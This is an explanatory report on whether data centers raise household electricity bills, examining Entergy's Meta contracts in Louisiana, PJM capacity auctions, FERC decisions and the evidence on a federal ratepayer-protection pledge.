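Entergy estimates that Cottonwood would then add $3.60 a month to a typical household's bill in the first year, instead of $7.27. Sisung expects the net cost to fall to 84 cents a month once Westlake opens, which Entergy projects for October 2030. The commission is also due to consider the settlement on 16 December.

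Cottonwood would fail the test for additive supply because buying it gives Entergy more power to sell in Louisiana but adds no new plant to the wider grid. The settlement is still a real gain for households, and it came from a commission case in which the staff's consultant could challenge Entergy's account. The settlement also suggests that the original terms had left other customers paying for some of Meta's growth.

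### Landry's $2.6 billion

Governor Jeff Landry said in July that the Meta deal would save Louisiana $2.6 billion, repeating Entergy's estimate. Entergy announced the seven-plant contract with Meta on 27 March 2026, three weeks after Meta signed the pledge, and projected that it would save Entergy's customers $2 billion over 20 years. Entergy added this to the $650 million in savings it had already claimed for the three-plant contract. Both companies said the seven-plant contract fitted the pledge, but the pledge is unlikely to have produced it, because a contract of this size probably took much longer than three weeks to negotiate.

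At the EPA event, Trump said the project would save "local residents" $2.6 billion on their electricity bills, Entergy reported. But the estimate covers all 1.1 million Entergy Louisiana customers, including businesses, across 58 parishes. Divided equally among those customers, $2.65 billion over 20 years would be about $120 a year each.

The figure also does not mean that bills will fall, since they could still rise for other reasons. *As Meta data center expands, advocates push harder for transparency* (States Newsroom, 2026) quotes an Entergy spokesperson as saying that bills would be "lower than they otherwise would have been." Meta's payments would help cover fixed costs, such as storm repairs, that other customers would otherwise pay in full.

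The estimated benefit of the seven-plant contract is small relative to its costs. Arbaje reports that Entergy expects $30.4 billion in revenue and $28.5 billion in costs, a benefit of about $1.9 billion, if Meta renews. If Meta leaves after 20 years, the benefit drops to $991 million, and a 3.5% rise in costs would eliminate it unless Meta covered the increase. Arbaje's group opposes the plants, but the figures are Entergy's own, and his criticism that the utility did not test lower demand or higher fuel costs is strong.

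On 25 June, four weeks before the EPA event, Landry ordered state officials to develop protections for ratepayers. In October he announced a framework for companies that want the state's sales tax exemption for data centers. Among other commitments, they must state in writing how they will protect existing customers from added costs. The tax exemption gives the state some leverage, but Logan Burke, who directs the Alliance for Affordable Energy, a Louisiana consumer group, said the state's economic development agency had no clear legal way to force a data center to comply.

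### The secrecy objection

Burke told the commissioners in 2025 that the settlement left customers "at the mercy of a nonpublic contract between two corporations." Entergy had filed the Meta contract to justify the plants but did not ask the commission to approve it, and the staff expressly did not endorse its terms. The commission kept the right to review Entergy's handling of the contract later, but by then the plants will probably be built, and the commission has already found that building them is prudent.

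Entergy's lawyers argued that the sealed material included competitively sensitive market information and that publishing it could harm customers as well as the company. This is plausible, because a turbine supplier that knew Entergy's budget could ask for a higher price, and the next data center company could demand the same concessions Meta had won. Entergy also gave confidential copies to the commission's staff and to opponents who signed confidentiality agreements. Before the 2025 vote, the parties submitted more than 1,400 requests for information, and the commission held a three-day hearing.

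Even with those safeguards, the Union of Concerned Scientists said, ten people who had signed a confidentiality agreement, most of them representing nonprofits, could not see the most restricted material. Households cannot check a minimum bill or termination fee they aren't allowed to see. AEP Ohio publishes these terms in its tariff, so it is hard to argue that all of them must stay secret.

The dispute sharpened in the case over the seven plants. Meta is not a party to it, so opponents obtained subpoenas requiring the company to support its claims about jobs and how much power it would use. Meta replied that the information was irrelevant to the decision and could expose proprietary technology. A judge at the commission ruled against Meta, but the commissioners overruled her 3 to 1 on 12 August, as reported in WRKF's *Louisiana PSC kills ruling that would force Meta to turn over key* (2026).

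Meta has a fair interest in protecting technical designs, but its expected power use is central to the case. Entergy relied on that estimate to decide how many plants to build and to calculate the benefit to other customers. If the estimate is too high, those customers could pay for plants nobody needs.

Three weeks before the vote on Meta's subpoenas, Meta, Entergy and Landry appeared with Trump to promote the pledge. Susan Stevens Miller, a lawyer at Earthjustice, called signing it "meaningless without legitimate transparency and enforceable protections." The pledge does not require companies to publish their contracts, so withholding the information did not violate the pledge.

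Opponents have since asked a state court to stop the commission's vote on the seven plants. They argue that the commission adopted its fast-track process without telling the public (Hawkins, 2026, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote on Entergy's Meta gas*). The financial terms of the Cottonwood settlement, including Meta's payments, would stand even if the commissioners rejected the plants.

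## Costs that state tariffs do not reach, and the evidence on household bills

AEP Ohio's tariff covers the cost of the utility's wires but not the price of having power plants available at peak times, which PJM sets in an auction for its whole region. Household bills can therefore rise even in a state that has adopted strict terms for data centers.

### How expected demand raises everyone's price

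In a capacity market, the grid operator forecasts peak demand for a future year and asks power plant owners what they would charge to have their plants available. It accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough capacity, and it pays every accepted plant the price of the highest accepted offer.

Suppose a region needs 1,000 megawatts of capacity. Existing plants offer 900 megawatts at $50 per megawatt per day and another 100 megawatts at $100. A developer offers 100 megawatts from a new plant at $300. The operator then learns of plans for a 100-megawatt data center.

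| | No data center | Data center expected | Data center expected, price capped at $150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity needed | 1,000 MW | 1,100 MW | 1,100 MW |
| Capacity bought | 1,000 MW | 1,100 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Price per megawatt-day | $100 | $300 | $150 |
| Total cost per day | $100,000 | $330,000 | $150,000 |

Without the cap, the data center pays $30,000 a day, which is the whole cost of the new plant. But other customers now pay $300,000 a day instead of $100,000, because the existing plants receive the higher price too. A state tariff that made the data center pay its full bill would collect the $30,000 but leave other customers paying the extra $200,000.

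The operator also has to buy capacity before it knows whether the data center will open. If the project fails, the remaining customers owe the full $330,000, minus whatever the operator recovers by reselling the surplus.

The price cap saves customers a lot of money, but the new plant doesn't get built and the region is 100 megawatts short. If the data center had paid for the new plant outside the auction, other customers would still have paid $100,000 a day and the region would have had enough power. In a capacity market, the pledge's promise to "build, bring, or buy" new supply therefore matters more than almost anything in a tariff.

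### PJM's prices

PJM's actual prices rose much more steeply, as PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) shows:

| Year of supply, starting in June | Price per megawatt-day | Capacity bought × price |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion |

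For a household that accounts for 2 kilowatts of peak demand, the auction price for 2024 works out to about $21 a year and the price for 2028 to about $237, if its supplier buys everything at that price. Many suppliers don't. When PJM (2026) announced the latest results, it noted that the $16.4 billion is not the total customers will pay, since some utilities own plants or have signed separate contracts.

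A cap held down the last three prices. PJM estimated that without it, the July 2026 auction would have cleared at $554.72 in most of the region and cost $13.3 billion more, while securing only about 77 more megawatts. That estimate strongly favors the cap for customers, but PJM could not tell how plant owners would have changed their offers without it. High prices are also supposed to persuade investors to build, which takes several years, and PJM acknowledges that a cap can reduce investment.

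The July auction left the region 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability target and brought in just 525 megawatts from new plants and upgrades. Howland (2026), in *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*, quotes an Aurora Energy analyst who concluded that the system "doesn't work to bring online new capacity." The shortfall would leave PJM with smaller reserves and a greater risk of blackouts in 2028, though blackouts are not certain.

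### How much of the increase is due to data centers

Joseph Bowring, who heads PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributed $6.3 billion of the July capacity auction's $16.4 billion cost to data centers, or 38%, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). He estimated their share of the last four auctions' cost at $29.4 billion out of $63.6 billion, or 46%.

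Most of this is the cost of preparing for data centers that have not been built. Utility Dive reported that in the auction before July's, the monitor attributed $6.5 billion to data centers, including about $6.2 billion for ones that were still unbuilt but might open in time.

These estimates compare the auction's total cost with and without data centers. They do not measure how much households pay on data centers' behalf. In the invented auction, the same method would attribute $230,000 a day to the data center, but the data center itself pays $30,000 of that, and factories and shops pay part of the rest.

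Capacity is only one part of the cost of wholesale power. Howland (2026) reported in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* that PJM's wholesale costs for 2026 had reached $56.7 billion by August, up 46%, and that data centers accounted for 9% of the total. That share is about $5.1 billion, which would explain less than a third of the increase even if all of it were new in 2026.

The rise in capacity prices also has other causes. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (2026) attributes the tighter market to growing demand, but adds that investors have been reluctant to build plants because nobody knows how many data centers will open and because PJM keeps considering major changes to its rules. PJM also changed how it rates the reliability of power plants in the auction where the price first jumped.

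In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) put most of the blame on PJM itself. They estimate that errors in PJM's planning model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027, and they consider the auction's design the main reason power bills in the region rose about 20%. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells access to a competing model, so it has an interest in finding PJM's model faulty.

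The two explanations can both be right, because when supply is tight, a small change in supply or demand can move the price a lot. If the operator in the invented auction had underrated its existing plants by 100 megawatts, correcting the error would have brought the price back to $100, and so would canceling the data center. Either could be called the cause of the same $200. The monitor's 38% and an estimate for modeling errors therefore can't be added together as separate shares of the bill.

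### Bowring's case for a separate auction

Bowring told Utility Dive that companies could not meet the pledge under PJM's current rules. Even if Google pays its own bill, its expected demand still raises the price for everyone else. He wants data centers to contract for their own generation where they can. PJM would hold separate auctions for the rest of the capacity they need, and data centers would pay for it under 15-year contracts.

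This would work only if the supply were additive in the pledge's sense, since signing up existing plants would take them out of the main auction. Bowring also argues that a separate auction would benefit the technology companies by giving them a reliable supply.

### The January 2026 statement of principles

In January 2026, before Trump announced the pledge, the White House and the governors of all 13 PJM states agreed on much of this in a statement of principles that asked PJM to change its market. The governors came from both parties and included Josh Shapiro and Wes Moore, who are not part of the pledge.

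The EPA describes three main parts: more than $15 billion of new power plants, a cap on what existing plants can earn in the capacity market, and a requirement that data centers pay for the plants built for them whether or not they use the power. The last requirement closely resembles the pledge's third commitment.

The governors and the White House could not order that construction, although the EPA calls the statement an agreement "to drive" it. PJM runs the auctions, and FERC has to approve changes to the auction rules. Of the three parts, the cap was the easiest to carry out because PJM had already used one in its previous two auctions.

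On 23 July, the day the pledge expanded, a White House spokeswoman said that PJM had failed to implement the principles and should do so "before it is too late," Boak reported. She also wanted PJM to reform its board and the process by which its member companies shape its rules. FERC's chairman was pressing for similar reforms and threatened to impose them if PJM did not act by September (Howland, 2026, *FERC will impose reforms if PJM fails to adopt changes by September*).

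The complaint was partly fair. Six months after the statement, PJM had not bought any of the new supply. But it had extended the cap, started matching large customers with developers of new plants in June, and, nine days before the event, announced that it would ask FERC to approve a special purchase of capacity.

### PJM's plan to buy more power

PJM calls this purchase the Reliability Backstop Procurement. PJM would buy enough capacity to cover the July shortfall, under commitments of up to 15 years, and charge the cost to the areas where large customers are driving demand. It would buy less if data center companies signed their own contracts for qualifying new supply.

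PJM told FERC that the success of its backstop auction plan would depend on states protecting their retail customers (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). PJM would bill the utilities and retail suppliers that serve data centers. If a state has no rule passing that charge on to the data centers, households could pay for plants that PJM bought because of the data centers.

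FERC suspended the plan on 29 September, the day before PJM was due to start accepting offers, so nobody could submit one. The five-month suspension was mainly due to concerns about how the plan divided the costs. PJM says that FERC "largely accepted" the proposal, while *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (Howland, 2026) describes a partial approval.

The Energy Department then intervened in the case to support FERC, in a filing that *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) calls rare. The department argued that PJM should be able to track whether each project opens, shrinks or is canceled, so that it can assign the cost of new plants to the customers responsible. The department's *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026) presents this position as consistent with the pledge and asks that large customers be allowed to "build,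 bring, or buy" their own capacity.

The filing could do more for households than another signature on the pledge, because PJM's members have to follow terms that FERC approves. But the department was only a party to the case, and FERC could ignore its advice.

In the same month, FERC rejected most of a companion plan under which PJM would have cut power to large customers that lacked matching new generation when supplies ran short. According to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026), FERC found that the plan intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory. Ohio cannot rewrite PJM's auction, and the decision shows that PJM cannot simply regulate Ohio's retail customers, so neither can easily fix the problem alone.

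PJM filed a revised purchase plan on 29 October, described in PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026). The plan would divide the cost among utility areas according to how much large customers' demand grows in each between the summer of 2026 and the year starting in June 2028. If one utility's area accounted for 40% of that growth, suppliers there would owe 40% of the cost. Demand from data centers already running in summer 2026 would not count as growth, even though it also contributes to the tight supply.

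The average price could not exceed $555 per megawatt-day. At that price, 6,800 megawatts would cost about $1.4 billion a year. PJM wants to open bidding on 1 March 2027 and publish the results on 10 May, if FERC approves the changes.

The purchase may be much smaller. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that, after utilities lowered their forecasts for large customers, analysts at Jefferies calculated that PJM might need as little as 630 megawatts. Construction would cost about $1.5 billion, a tenth of the amount in the January statement, at roughly the price per megawatt that Entergy expects to pay for its seven Louisiana plants. This would disappoint anyone who wanted a building program, but households would be better off than if PJM bought power for data centers that never opened.

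The lower forecasts also raised doubts about the next regular auction, scheduled for December. In November, state consumer advocates and the market monitor urged PJM to postpone it until data centers were out of the forecast. They warned that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). But a delay would set back PJM's effort to return to holding auctions three years ahead, which gives developers more time to build.

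PJM has also proposed studying new power plants and large customers together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). That could make it easier for a data center to bring its own power supply, but it would not determine who pays when a data center doesn't.

### Transmission in the Carolinas

Outside PJM, state tariffs can also fail to cover the cost of high-voltage lines. A state tariff applies to a utility's retail customers, but cooperatives and town-owned utilities often use a larger utility's transmission lines under terms that FERC approves. If a data center buys its power from a cooperative, the larger utility's retail tariff does not cover it, even if that utility has to upgrade its lines.

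On 9 October 2026, FERC approved terms that Duke Energy Carolinas had proposed to protect its customers from the costs of connecting large loads. FERC approved them over objections that costs could still shift (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves Duke large load transmission rules despite cost-shift concerns*). Commissioner David Rosner called the terms "meaningful, if imperfect, new protections." He also said consumer protections were "inadequate across the country" and that FERC might need to do more.

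Rosner's second remark is hard to reconcile with the White House's suggestion that the pledge already protects 263 million people. He made it eleven weeks after the pledge expanded, and Duke Energy was one of the signers. FERC's approval also covers only Duke Energy Carolinas, so customers of utilities that have not proposed such terms do not benefit from it unless FERC writes a general rule.

### What official prices can show

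Plautz and colleagues reported that electricity prices rose about 4% in the year to mid-2026, faster than overall inflation. The figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' price index, the best official measure of what households pay. The increase had slowed in the latest month, but federal forecasters expected prices to keep rising.

The index is good evidence of how prices changed but very weak evidence of why. A household's price can rise because of storm repairs, gas prices, old equipment or data centers, and the index does not separate these causes. A national average also hides large regional differences. A household in Ohio may be paying PJM's capacity prices, while one in Idaho, which is outside PJM, is not.

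### What studies of past growth can show

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and Brattle compared US states where demand grew quickly from 2019 to 2024 with states where it didn't, and found that growth in demand tended to lower average retail prices. This fits E3's finding of no systematic cost shifting. Such comparisons can help researchers get closer to a cause, but they can show only correlation.

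The usual explanation is that growth spreads fixed costs over more sales. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, or 10 cents of fixed cost per kilowatt-hour. A data center then buys another billion kilowatt-hours. The fixed cost per kilowatt-hour falls to about 9.1 cents if the utility has spare plants and lines, but rises to about 10.9 cents if it has to spend another $200 million a year on new ones.

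The same amount of growth can lower prices or raise them, depending on how much spare capacity there is. Utilities in many states had spare capacity in the years the studies cover, but PJM's auctions suggest that it has none for 2028. Growth could therefore have lowered prices before 2025, as a study might find, and still be raising them in PJM now, as Bowring says.

The average price of electricity can also fall without any household paying less. If households buy 10 billion kilowatt-hours at 17 cents and a data center then buys 5 billion at 8 cents, the average price drops from 17 cents to 14, but the households still pay 17. This may not show up in studies of average prices across all customers, so studies of residential rates alone are more useful.

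### What forecasts can show

The consulting firm ICF has projected that rising demand for electricity could increase monthly bills by 15% to 40% by 2030, according to Boak. Measured from 2026, that is about 3.6% to 8.8% a year. The low end is slightly below households' most recent increase, and the high end is more than twice that increase.

A forecast like this can account for shortages that a study of 2019 to 2024 could not. But it depends on assumptions about how many data centers open, what new plants cost and what regulators decide, and the wide range reflects how uncertain those are. It also covers growing demand generally, so the 40% does not measure the cost of data centers alone. In autumn 2026, lower forecasts cut a planned PJM purchase by up to 90%, which is a good reason not to treat the high end as the most likely outcome.

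### Trump's claim and Climate Power's reply

Trump's prediction that surplus power from data centers would lower household bills could come true where a data center builds more generation than it needs or pays more than it costs to serve. There is little evidence that it will hold for the whole country. In the PJM grid region, where about a fifth of Americans live, the July auction ended with a shortage for the year starting in June 2028, and the price stayed at the cap.

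Entergy's claim about Louisiana, that bills will be lower than they would have been without Meta's payments, is easier to defend.

Climate Power's figure of an 18% rise since Trump took office is hard to reconcile with the official figure of 4% for the most recent year. Both can be right only if prices rose about 13% in the first half of 2025, or if the two figures measure different things. For example, comparing winter prices with summer ones can exaggerate an increase.

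States Newsroom reported that the group also pointed to rate increases of up to $9 a month in Missouri, North Carolina, Connecticut, New Mexico and Oregon. Missouri's governor had signed the pledge, and Oregon had one of the strictest data center laws in the country. But utilities in both states could still raise rates for reasons unrelated to data centers, so these increases aren't evidence that the pledge or the law failed.

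Climate Power's figures are evidence against the idea that bills were already falling, but they do little to test Trump's prediction about future bills.

### Whether any data could show an effect of the pledge

Data on household bills cannot yet show any effect of the pledge. In PJM, the capacity prices that households will pay through May 2028 come from auctions held before the first companies signed the pledge in March 2026. The first auction after that was in July 2026, and its price applies from June 2028.

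A modest effect from the pledge would not show up even in that price, because the price was at the cap. PJM estimates that it would have been about 70% higher without the cap. If the pledge had persuaded companies to bring a few hundred megawatts of their own supply, the price would still have been $325.

Elsewhere, a utility that signed in July would need approval for any new terms before a data center could connect under them. The main test of those terms would come when a data center left or used less power than its operator had promised, which may be years away.

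When the data arrive, researchers will struggle to isolate the pledge's effect on household bills. According to the White House, signers deliver 80% of the country's household and business power, which leaves few utilities to compare them with. Many signers already had large-load tariffs, and several states passed laws at about the same time. If bills in those places rise more slowly, the tariffs and laws will be a likelier explanation than the pledge.

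Contracts will provide evidence sooner than household bills will. PJM plans to reduce its special purchase by the amount of new capacity that large customers have secured for themselves. If it publishes the size and buyers of those contracts with the results in May 2027, the public can see whether the companies that promised to bring their own power have done so in the region where other customers most need them to.
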